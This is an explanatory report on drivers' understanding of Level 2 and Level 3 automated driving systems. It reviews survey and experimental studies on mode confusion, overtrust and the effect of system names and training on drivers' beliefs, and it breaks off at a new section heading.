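# How well drivers understand the automated driving systems they supervise, and what discourages them from learning

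## What a driver supervises and what understanding it requires

Most cars with automated driving still need a human driver. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver either watches it or waits for a signal to take over, depending on the kind of system. One car often has several kinds, so the driver's job can change during a trip.

Engineers classify the systems on a six-level scale, J3016, published by the standards body SAE International. A Level 0 car has no driving automation. At Level 1, the car handles one part of the driving, such as with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front. Level 2 combines speed control with steering. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) describes Level 3 and 4 systems as able to drive without the driver's input in specified settings. A Level 5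 car could do so everywhere. The scale ranks systems by how they divide the work between car and person, not by how well they drive, so a very capable system can be at a low level.

### What the driver does at Level 2 and at Level 3

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The driver is responsible for the driving even when not touching the controls, and has to notice trouble without any prompt from the car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, even though it takes owners through city traffic and past construction zones. An Uber driver quoted in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) estimates that he relies on it about 95% of the time. In California, texting at the wheel is illegal even when the system is on.

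At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals. The task of spotting the system's limits passes from the person to the system. The person keeps the task of responding. (Who is liable when either of them fails also differs between the levels.)

The set conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for one type of Level 3 system, the Automated Lane Keeping System, shows how narrow these conditions can be. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, summarises the regulation. A driver may switch on such a system only where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic and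 the road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The first version of the rule limited speed to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes during a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the car brings itself to safety when nobody takes over. The regulation does not itself rule out night, rain, tunnels or roadworks, and leaves each maker to state the limits of its own system. Two Level 3 cars with the same approval can therefore reach their limits at different places, so learning one car's limits does not teach a driver the other's.

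A car sends its driver two kinds of signal. A takeover request tells the driver to resume control because the system has reached a limit, usually with a sound and a lit message. Level 3 depends on this signal. An attention reminder, used mainly at Level 2, warns the driver when the car's sensors suggest that they have stopped supervising. To check this, earlier versions of Tesla's software looked for periodic input at the steering wheel; according to TechSpot, the company now relies on a camera inside the cabin. Although the two signals have different causes, both may reach the driver as a chime and a coloured message.

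### What is on sale in late 2026

Nearly every such system that a private buyer can order is Level 2. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions as of July, and 34.2% had Navigate on Autopilot, the Chinese industry's name for assistance that follows a navigation route.

Tesla's supervised system has the widest documented availability. By late November, 12 EU states had approved it: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, also reports that Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October, after Germany objected that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026) dates a committee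 vote on the EU authorisation to 15 December and describes availability in China as limited. The best list for the rest of the world comes from a vendor's blog, which is a weak source. Yeslak's *Tesla reveals map of countries pending FSD approval* (2026) names the United States, Canada, Mexico, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand as of June.

Mercedes and BMW have both retreated from Level 3 automation. Mercedes introduced its Drive Pilot in 2022, and BMW introduced its Personal Pilot in 2024 as a €6,000 option. BMW left the option out of the 7 Series facelift of spring 2026 because of limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes had already pulled back with its revised S-Class. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran) reports that Mercedes temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot in the United States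 in January. It had been the only system there for private cars that let the driver look away. Narrow operating conditions had much to do with the poor demand. The German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, until recently, at up to 60 km/h. S&P Global (2026) notes that they regularly deactivated, which disappointed customers.

China is moving the other way, though so far only with trials. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave conditional approval to two Level 3 models, one from Changan for selected roads in Chongqing and one from BAIC for selected roads in Beijing, where 30 cars began running in January. Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei, but it does not allow the company to sell Level 3 cars to customers (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, 2026,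 *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*). General Motors plans to offer its own system first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Some maker may still be selling a Level 3 car somewhere, but for practical purposes private drivers in late 2026 are Level 2 drivers. Most of what researchers know about Level 3 drivers comes from simulators and staged road tests.

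Buyers also see levels that are not on the SAE scale. BMW and Mercedes now use the term "Level 2+", and Chinese makers have advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9", but a driver in an "L2.9" car has the same duties as a driver at Level 2. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) reports that a mandatory Chinese standard rules out such unverified claims.

### One car at the roadworks

A car might be travelling at about 50 km/h in slow motorway traffic, with its automated steering and speed control on. Beyond a bend, a road crew has ground away the white lines and shifted the lane to the left with a row of cones.

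Suppose first that the system is Level 2 and its camera loses the lane lines. Depending on the model, the steering may follow the vehicle ahead, follow a scrap of old marking toward the cones, or switch off. It may switch off with a loud chime or with only a small symbol turning grey, and the speed control may stay on. The driver has to act before finding out which of these will happen. A driver who responds correctly sees the cones some seconds earlier, expects the steering to fail there, and is already steering when the lines end.

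With a Level 3 system, the driver of the same car may be reading a message when the car nears the roadworks. If the maker has excluded roadworks from the operating conditions, the system must detect them and issue a takeover request. The driver looks up, works out where the lane goes and who is alongside, and takes control by whatever action the car accepts, such as pressing two buttons or turning the wheel firmly. If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, typically by slowing to a stop. If the maker designed the system to handle roadworks, it issues no request and the driver can go on reading.

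A driver using a Level 3 system can read until the car signals them to take over, but doing the same at Level 2 may send the car into traffic cones. The driver cannot tell from the road which rule applies.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Drivers predict how a system will behave from their beliefs about what it does, when it will act and where it fails. Psychologists call these beliefs a mental model. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) use a shorter definition from the psychologist Donald Norman, an internal representation of what automation can and cannot do. Novakazi's broader account includes the system's main features, how its parts work and relate to one another, and how they should behave under different outside conditions.

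It helps to split a supervising driver's understanding into four kinds of knowledge, because a driver can have some without the others. In the roadworks example, they are as follows.

| The driver must know | At Level 2 | At Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions the car has | Steering and speed control are separate functions, and one can stop without the other | The car has a Level 3 function, perhaps alongside Level 2 assistance |
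| Which function is active | Whether the steering is still on, and how the display shows that it is off | Whether Level 3 is on before looking away, and what stays on after taking over |
| What the active function can do | It may need visible lines, and may fail at roadworks without warning | Whether it can handle roadworks, and what the car does if nobody responds |
| What the driver must do | Watch throughout, and steer before the lines end | Stay awake and within reach of the controls, recognise the request, look, then take over |

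Some drivers don't know whether they use a particular system, which is easy to overlook. Mohammad and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 838 licensed drivers and found that about 6% answered "I don't know if I use it" when asked about adaptive cruise control. That figure leaves out anyone who was confident but wrong.

Errors of the second and third kind, being wrong about which automated function is active or about what it does, are called mode confusion. Novakazi cites a simulator study in which this confusion arose especially during transitions between modes, and argues that each additional mode makes a car's automation harder to understand. Bazilinskyy and colleagues review on-road research that found such confusion after drivers came out of Level 3. The driver at the roadworks, who has just taken the wheel, is at this point and may wonder how much help remains.

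Drivers also have to relearn what a function can do when it changes. On 3 November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority said it had approved a change to Tesla's supervised system in Europe. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the software may now exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50%.

Unlike the other kinds of understanding, the fourth, knowing what the driver must do, is hard to learn by watching the car. A driver can learn a good deal about what a function does by watching it work, but the driver's duties depend on the level of automation and the law. A car that steers through the cones perfectly looks the same from the driver's seat whether the driver was free to read or was supposed to be watching.

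### Understanding, trust and attention

Understanding is what the driver believes about the system, trust is how willing the driver is to rely on it, and attention is where the driver's eyes and mind are at a given moment. The three affect one another. Earlier work cited by Novakazi established that drivers can come to distrust a system when it behaves differently from what they expected. Mohammad and colleagues argue that an accurate mental model supports an appropriate degree of trust, and so keeps drivers from misuse (relying on a function in situations it cannot handle) and disuse (leaving it off where it would help).

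However, none of the three can substitute for another. A driver may know that the steering fails at roadworks and still be looking at a phone when the cones appear. Another may know almost nothing about the system but watch the road constantly out of nervousness. A cabin camera would not detect the second driver's lack of understanding, because it can only check where the driver is looking.

Accident reports can fail to distinguish between attention, trust and understanding. In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla Model S that was running on Autopilot, the company's earlier driver assistance system. The car gave no collision warning and did not slow down, and the driver did not intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote of "inattention due to overreliance" (quoted in Novakazi). That phrase describes inattention caused by too much trust, but it does not establish what the driver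 believed the system could do, or whether a more accurate belief would have kept his eyes on the road.

A driver with a legal duty to supervise an automated driving system is responsible for catching its mistakes. To catch one, the driver must be watching when it happens and recognize it as a mistake. The legal duty doesn't ensure that the driver will do either, and drivers get little practice at either during hours in which the system makes no mistakes.

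Knowledgeable drivers may keep watching the road even when the system allows them to look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners in the Netherlands, into a car whose Level 3 system was actually a hidden human driver. The researchers told them beforehand that their main task was to monitor the system and to take over whenever they felt it necessary. In real traffic jams, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They also took control 43 times without a request, and they kept scanning the mirrors and neighbouring lanes while the system was on. The researchers conclude that safe use of Level 3 requires active monitoring, which makes it less distinct from Level 2. But the assessors' instructions were already close to those for Level 2, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what an owner would do when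 allowed to read a phone.

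## What drivers know and get wrong about their own systems

### Which functions the car has

Drivers can hardly know the limits of a function if they do not know their car has it. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a recent car. According to an equipment catalogue, every one of these cars came standard with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which steers to hold the car in its lane. Yet 17.1% of respondents said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

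It is hard to establish what equipment each car in such a study has, because no public dataset matches respondents to the verified equipment of their cars, and the owners' own reports are what the researchers were testing. They instead used a guide from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, which lists standard safety equipment by model and trim. They included only cars from model year 2021 onwards that came with both functions as standard, which left 137 models from 30 makes. Any owner of one of these cars who answered "no" was therefore wrong, and the researchers could tell without inspecting the car. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of the 2,821 who started, the researchers excluded 1,334 because they had no licence, an older car or a model that was not on the list.

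After each yes-or-no answer, the owners rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 73% were very or fully confident in their answer on adaptive cruise control, compared with about 78% on lane keeping, which they got wrong more often. Owners who were more confident were right more often, but the researchers also found overconfidence among those who chose 4 or 5, mainly about lane keeping. That finding is weaker than the others because it depends on assuming that a rating of 5 meant the owner expected to be right every time, which the respondents never said.

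Owners of newer cars did much better. For lane keeping, the predicted share of correct answers rose from about 61% for 2021 cars to over 90% for 2025 cars. For adaptive cruise control, it rose from about 80% to 94%. Age, gender and years of holding a licence made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who did more of their driving on highways and in free-flowing traffic were more confident but not clearly more accurate.

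The owners also ticked reasons for their confidence or doubt. Those who were confident and right mostly ticked "I used it", and many also said that a dealer had explained the function or that the car's feedback was clear. Owners who were confident and wrong seldom ticked use or a dealer's explanation, and unusually many ticked "I don't know". Doubtful owners who were wrong tended to say that they had never tried the function or had been given no information about it. Those who were doubtful and right complained more often of confusing names.

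Mohammad and colleagues conclude that owners lack information and a first experience of using the functions, and they suggest that sales staff demonstrate each one once. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because someone who believes that a car has no adaptive cruise control will not tick "I used it". The mistaken belief may therefore cause the lack of use, rather than result from it. The researchers describe their results as associations.

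Every car in the sample had both functions, so the survey could identify owners who wrongly said their car lacked one, but not owners who wrongly believed their car had one. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because a driver who makes it may wait for steering that never comes. Nobody checked the individual cars against the catalogue, so an error in the catalogue would count as an owner's mistake. The researchers call their figures evidence of likely inaccuracy, not proof. They also suspect that awareness is lower among car owners in general, because people who take paid online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology.

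*Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a larger American survey, allowed drivers to answer that they were unsure what their car had. It covered 3,466 drivers, also recruited through Prolific, in August and September 2025. Among those who had bought a car in the past five years, 8% of new-car buyers and 12% of used-car buyers were unsure whether it had adaptive cruise control. For lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, 15% and 18% were unsure. Between 16% and 33% of people who had recently rented or borrowed a car were unsure about one function or the other. The researchers had no independent record of the cars, so these figures don't include drivers who were sure but wrong.

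Mason and colleagues attribute some of the uncertainty to owner's manuals, which often cover every version of a model and describe optional functions with the words "if equipped". Even a conscientious reader may therefore not learn which functions their own car has. Buyers who knew that they had a function often did not know basic facts about how it worked. Of those with adaptive cruise control, 31% did not know whether theirs worked in stop-and-go traffic. More than a quarter of those with lane centring did not know whether it could run without adaptive cruise control. The driver at the roadworks needs this kind of knowledge, because the speed control may still be on after the steering has switched off.

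### What the functions can do

Mason and colleagues also gave their respondents 28 statements to mark true or false, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centring. For example, it is false that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent, and true that sun glare may affect lane centring. Buyers got about 65% right on adaptive cruise control and 67% on lane centring, with no real difference between buyers of new and used cars.

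These scores are poor, since random guessing would average 50%. Someone who knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 65%. Owning a system doesn't seem to teach drivers much about it either. Mason and colleagues cite an earlier survey by DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in which owners of adaptive cruise control scored 52% on questions about how it works and people without it scored 47%.

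The respondents' confidence averaged between 61% and 65% on a scale from 0 to 100%, close to their average scores. But averages can match even when individuals badly misjudge their own knowledge, and confident drivers were only somewhat more likely to be knowledgeable. Mason and colleagues divided the drivers at the median score and at the median confidence. Of the drivers in the lower half for knowledge, 41% were in the upper half for confidence, compared with 59% of those in the upper half for knowledge. New-car buyers also rated their own understanding higher than used-car buyers did, but scored no better.

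Only 12% to 15% of buyers said that adaptive cruise control or lane centring had ever behaved unexpectedly. Some of the wrong answers were surely guesses, but many owners probably hold false beliefs that their driving has never exposed.

Interviews give a better idea of what drivers' false beliefs are. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (2025), Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues lent a Tesla Model S to ten commuters in Iowa for one working week each. All already owned a car with adaptive cruise control, and none had used Autopilot. In two sessions, the researchers taught them how to operate the system, but not how it behaves in the situations they would later be asked about. The commuters were told to use it only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. The researchers then interviewed nine of the ten, using questions of the form "What does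 the car do if...?"

Eight of the nine drivers knew they should not use the system on an icy road, mostly because they realised ice would hide the lane markings. The ninth thought the car could probably detect ice and switch its steering off. Only two correctly said the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four believed it could handle all three, one believed it could handle all but intersections, and two said they did not know.

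The difference may come from what the commuters had seen the car do. They had watched it follow lane markings for a week, so they could work out what would happen when ice covered the markings. They had seen nothing on the highway to indicate whether the car could recognise a traffic light, and most assumed that it could. The study had nine participants, none of them owners, so it can show that such errors occur but not how common they are. The training and the prospect of an interview may also have made the participants more attentive than ordinary drivers.

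The correct answers have also changed since then. The test car had an early version of Autopilot, and the driving was part of a project that Gaspar and Carney first described in 2019. Tesla's current supervised system drives through city traffic. An owner who wrongly believed in 2019 that the car could handle driving in town might, without having learned anything, be closer to the truth today with much the same belief.

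### Why the same score can hide opposite mistakes

A percentage of correct answers also doesn't show in which direction a driver is wrong. Suppose drivers A and B judge a list of statements about what their system can do, half of them true. Driver A accepts 90% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, while driver B accepts 40% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Both answer 65% correctly, but A tends to overestimate the system and B tends to underestimate it.

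The average of 65% that Mason and colleagues found for adaptive cruise control could come from drivers who overestimate the system or from drivers who underestimate it. A driver who is right about 90% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones averages 65%. This driver expects the car to do many things it cannot do and may fail to step in. A driver with those two scores reversed has the same average, but doubts much of what the car can do and may leave a useful function off.

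Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of true statements that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false statements that the person accepts. A function z converts each rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 90% becomes 1.28 and a rate of 10% becomes −1.28. Two quantities follow:

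Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells true statements from false ones, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias measures whether a person leans toward accepting or rejecting statements. It is negative for someone inclined to accept them, positive for someone inclined to reject them, and 0 for someone who leans neither way.

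| | H | F | Correct | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Driver B | 40% | 10% | 65% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 | +0.77 |

The two drivers know the same amount about the system, but driver A overestimates what it can do and driver B underestimates it to the same degree. Driver A therefore needs to learn what the system cannot do, and driver B needs to learn what it can.

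The meaning of the bias depends on what the statements describe. If they described limitations, such as trouble in heavy rain, a person who accepted too many would be underestimating the system. The percentage score depends on the mix of true and false statements. On a test with 34 true statements and 15 false ones, driver A would score 75% and driver B 55%, even though neither driver's knowledge had changed. Someone who agreed with every statement would score 69%.

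That mix comes from a questionnaire that Huang, Wang and colleagues gave to 287 drivers in China for *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model*. They say they were the first to apply signal detection to what drivers know about these systems. All the respondents owned a Tesla, Xpeng, NIO, Li or WEY with Level 2 functions that went beyond steering and speed control, such as automatic lane changes. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, and the researchers checked the answers against the manual for each respondent's model. They scored the ratings by degree, so a 5 for a true statement counted as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a miss.

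The table gives the average sensitivity and bias they found. The last two columns show what the formulas give for a driver with exactly those averages.

| Statements about | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c | Accepts true | Accepts false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.4 | −1.1 | 90% | 82% |
| Lane centring | 0.3 | −0.9 | 85% | 77% |
| Functions beyond these | 0.2 | −1.1 | 88% | 84% |
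| Limitations | 0.4 | −0.8 | 84% | 73% |

These drivers could barely tell true statements from false ones. Sensitivity was lowest for the newer functions, where the average driver accepted false statements almost as readily as true ones. The scoring exaggerates the ignorance of cautious drivers. A driver who rated every true statement 4 and every false one 3 would have leaned toward the correct answer each time, but would have a sensitivity of only about 0.5. Caution cannot explain these results, though, because an 82% acceptance rate for false statements corresponds to an average rating of about 5 out of 6.

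The drivers seem to have overrated their cars, as driver A does, but the row for limitations shows that they also accepted limitations that do not exist. That is the opposite error, so part of the bias may be a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire puts forward. Such a habit is unlikely to explain all of it. Respondents who trusted their systems more were readier to believe in functions but no readier to believe in limitations, and a habit of agreeing should have affected both. Sensitivity had no link with trust, so trust in this group had little to do with knowing what the car could do. The survey cannot establish whether believing in more functions produced the trust or the other way round.

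Huang and colleagues found no sign that time with the car improves knowledge. Drivers who had owned their car for more than a year were less able than newer owners to tell true statements about lane centring from false ones, and more inclined to believe in the advanced functions. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis evidently of the same responses, sorted the 287 drivers into four groups by their answers. Only 27 of them (9%) had a relatively strong grasp of adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

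The respondents do not represent Chinese drivers in general. The researchers recruited them through owners' groups on social media, 262 of the 287 were men, and their average age was about 30. They also answered before August 2023, and navigation-following assistance has since become common in China. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used few statements for this kind of measurement, particularly false ones, with 15 divided among four subjects.

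### Drivers who treat Level 2 as self-driving

Drivers can score well on questions about a system's functions and limitations and still misunderstand their own job. The best-known figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems by phone and online: General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the IIHS summary of the survey, reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

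The wording of this finding varies. The abstract on the institute's site also describes users as comfortable treating their systems as self-driving, while the study's entry in TRID, a catalogue of transport research, describes them as comfortable letting the systems drive "without having to watch the road". A driver can feel comfortable doing this without misunderstanding the system. Some of these drivers may have thought that the car needed no supervision. Others may have known that it did, but trusted it too much and stopped worrying after months without trouble. The percentages don't separate the two groups.

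Drivers have the same duty in all three cars, so the gap between 53% and 12% needs another explanation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that some regular users poorly understand their system's limits and that its design appears to contribute. Design is a plausible cause, but the survey cannot isolate its effect because people choose their cars. People who buy a Cadillac with Super Cruise may differ from people who buy a Nissan in age, income and interest in gadgets. The groups were also fairly small, with 200 Super Cruise users and 202 ProPILOT Assist users.

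Those answers are now four years old, and no one has repeated the question in a newer survey of people who use today's much more capable systems. A later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, described in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, covered how they behave when a system lets them steer along with it, but did not test what they know.

### What a questionnaire misses

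Questions answered at home cannot show whether drivers would know, in the car, which function is on. Much mode confusion involves not knowing this, and the active function can change several times in one trip. Mohammad and colleagues measured whether owners know that their car has a function at all, which is a precondition for knowing whether it is active.

Asking drivers whether they agree with ready-made statements may also overstate what they know. A driver who reads that the system may have difficulty in construction zones can agree without ever having thought of it, and may not think of it again when approaching one. The open questions that Salehi and colleagues asked are closer to what driving requires, because drivers have to supply the answer themselves. But the researchers warn that even these interview answers do not directly predict behaviour. Simulator studies have tested the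 link between knowledge and driving, with mixed results.

The answer keys are also open to some doubt. Huang and colleagues marked their respondents against the manuals, and a manual may warn of difficulties that the car usually handles. An owner who has driven through roadworks fifty times without trouble, and therefore denies that the system may have difficulty there, is marked wrong. The answer fits those fifty drives, but the owner overestimates how reliably they predict the next one. A true-or-false question does not distinguish that mistake from simple ignorance.

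These studies also provide no evidence about drivers at Level 3. Every respondent was describing driver assistance, and hardly anyone owns a Level 3 car. The samples are weak throughout, consisting of paid survey-takers, members of owners' groups and nine commuters from Iowa. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) has a better sample, weighted to be nationally representative, but it measures how people feel about automation, which is a poor substitute for measuring what they know about it.

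The same foundation, a charity that American motoring clubs support, has started a new set of surveys that will cover drivers' knowledge. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), the work runs from early 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 and could become annual. There are no published results yet. The published plan does not mention checking respondents' answers against the equipment in their cars. Without that check, the new surveys would again fail to identify drivers who are confident that their car has a function it lacks.

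## How drivers form and revise their beliefs about a system

Drivers start forming beliefs about an automated driving system before they use it. One participant in a road test in Gothenburg was keen to try the car's second driving mode in the city and said they had read that it worked well there. They could not have read about it, because the researchers had built the prototype solely for the test.

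Novakazi reports the remark in an analysis that combines four studies: this road test, a similar one in San Francisco, an online survey of about 2,100 drivers in four countries, and a study that used seven months of driving data from 132 cars and interviews with 12 drivers. In both road tests, a hidden person simulated the automation, and the 36 participants were new to such systems.

According to Novakazi, drivers bring expectations to a car from the news, friends and systems they have driven before. They then interpret the car's behaviour and displays in light of those expectations. Another participant in Gothenburg saw the car slow gently for a vehicle joining the road, and inferred that the system had also noticed the car behind. In fact, the hidden person was driving. Novakazi's evidence is largely what drivers said, so it can show what influences their beliefs but not how strongly.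 To measure the strength of an influence, researchers have to vary it and compare the results.

### Names and descriptions

The simplest comparison, in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), varies only the system's name. Interviewers telephoned 2,005 American drivers in 2018 and asked each of them about two of five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. They gave each system's name, but not its brand or what it did, and asked which behaviours would be safe while it was on.

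*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports a survey of which behaviours people thought were safe with driving systems identified by five different names. For Autopilot, 48% of respondents thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought it was safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and the other names differed much less from one another.

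Respondents may already have known the name Autopilot, though, from Tesla's publicity and a fatal crash in 2016, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of its reputation. Most respondents had also never driven a Level 2 car, and owners might later correct the first impressions that the survey measured.

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave Cadillac's Super Cruise two invented names so that the reputation of a real name would not influence drivers. They taught 90 drivers from the Washington area, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car, to use the system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do and how it relieved the driver. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed the system's limits and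 the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. Each driver answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway with the system, and then answered many of the same questions.

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The researchers also described eight possible collisions, such as a car in the next lane moving across, and asked whether the system would prevent each one. The AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group about all eight. Some of that confidence contradicted the training they had just received. All the training material had stated that the system could not respond to a vehicle moving in from the side or to a construction worker standing in the road, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the experiment (2020).

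Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their experiment can't show how much the name contributed. The combined effect is more useful to know, because advertisers choose both. The experiment also shows that a maker can mislead drivers without telling them anything false.

More neutral descriptions seem to affect drivers' beliefs less. In *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024) compared two descriptions of Level 3 automation for the European research project Hi-Drive. They recruited 211 people from a German institute's panel of test drivers. About half read a translation of SAE's technical chart, and the rest read a description that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had written for ordinary users. All participants then judged whether 12 statements about such systems were correct.

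The two groups scored equally well. Almost everyone knew that the car would ask them to take over if the system failed. But they did no better than chance when asked whether the system switches itself on as soon as conditions allow, which it does not. A driver with this misconception might look away when entering a motorway, believing the car had taken over. Metz and colleagues also described four specific systems and asked whether each was Level 3. For a Level 2 system called "Motorway Pilot", 42% answered correctly, which is worse than guessing.

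The equal scores do not prove that descriptions have no effect. Every participant read one of the two, so the researchers could not tell how much either had taught. Both descriptions also came from organizations with nothing to sell. People who took to new technology more readily scored higher, mainly on three questions about operating the system. Metz and colleagues suspect that these people drew on their experience with cruise control, which also has to be switched on and is not always available.

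Even drivers who knew the SAE scale could not rely on a system's name to tell them their duties. The 2017 Mercedes E-Class whose display the IIHS tested had a Level 2 system called Drive Pilot, and Mercedes later gave the same name to its Level 3 system. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents broad agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user need not pay attention, yet Tesla sold a driver assistance system as Full Self-Driving.

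### From the showroom to the first drive

Salespeople can correct a mistaken impression given by a system's name, but they may also make it worse. Singer and Jenness describe a 2017 study in which Abraham and colleagues questioned salespeople for six car brands around Boston. The quality of the explanations varied widely, and many salespeople gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical systems. The study did not examine what their customers went on to believe.

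Experience can correct a bad explanation if the driver encounters the situations it got wrong. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people either an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out potential problems, or one that added problems that did not exist. The participants' beliefs differed greatly at first, but became more accurate over three trips in a driving simulator across six weeks.

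People who had read the incomplete description trusted the system at first, but lost trust with each drive and ended up trusting it less than any other group did, presumably because they kept running into problems it had left out. Trust generally grew in the other groups. A maker that wants customers to keep using a system therefore has some reason to describe its problems, at least those that customers will soon discover.

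The convergence also implies that participants stopped believing in the imaginary problems after driving for a while without meeting any. They were right to do so, but a driver who has not yet met a real problem has the same evidence and may also conclude that the problem does not exist.

Something similar happened to the drivers of AutonoDrive and DriveAssist. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group correctly said that the system did not respond to vehicles alongside, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. Neither group had significantly changed its answers, and an uneventful motorway trip would have given them little reason to. The groups did move closer together on the eight possible collisions, and by the end they differed clearly on only three, but this was because the DriveAssist group became more confident while the AutonoDrive group stayed much the same.

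Some of the new confidence was wrong. Thirty-one miles of good performance had persuaded people that the car could handle situations they had not met on the drive. For example, the system would not slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed, but the share of the DriveAssist group who thought it would rose from 27% before driving to 62% afterwards. Across 18 questions about steering and speed control, every significant change in either group was toward more confidence.

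The best evidence on first use of a Level 3 system comes from *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025), a Darmstadt study of 29 people who had never used such a system. Participants answered a questionnaire before receiving any information, again after a short instructional video, and a third time after driving with Mercedes' Drive Pilot on a German motorway. The researchers scored participants' beliefs for accuracy and completeness (how much of the system the beliefs covered).

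At the start, participants mostly understood the system's core functions but had many gaps and misconceptions about its limits and operation. The video improved both the accuracy and the completeness of their knowledge, and even helped with some limits it did not explicitly cover. The drive improved accuracy further, but completeness fell, particularly for limits that had not come up on the road. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth conclude that knowledge of rarely encountered limits decays quickly unless reinforced.

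It is unclear whether the drive caused this loss, because all 29 people went through the same three stages and no comparison group watched the video without driving afterward. Some forgetting would be normal even without the drive, and answering the same questions three times may also have improved accuracy. Still, the loss appeared after a single drive with a real system in real traffic.

### Months of ownership

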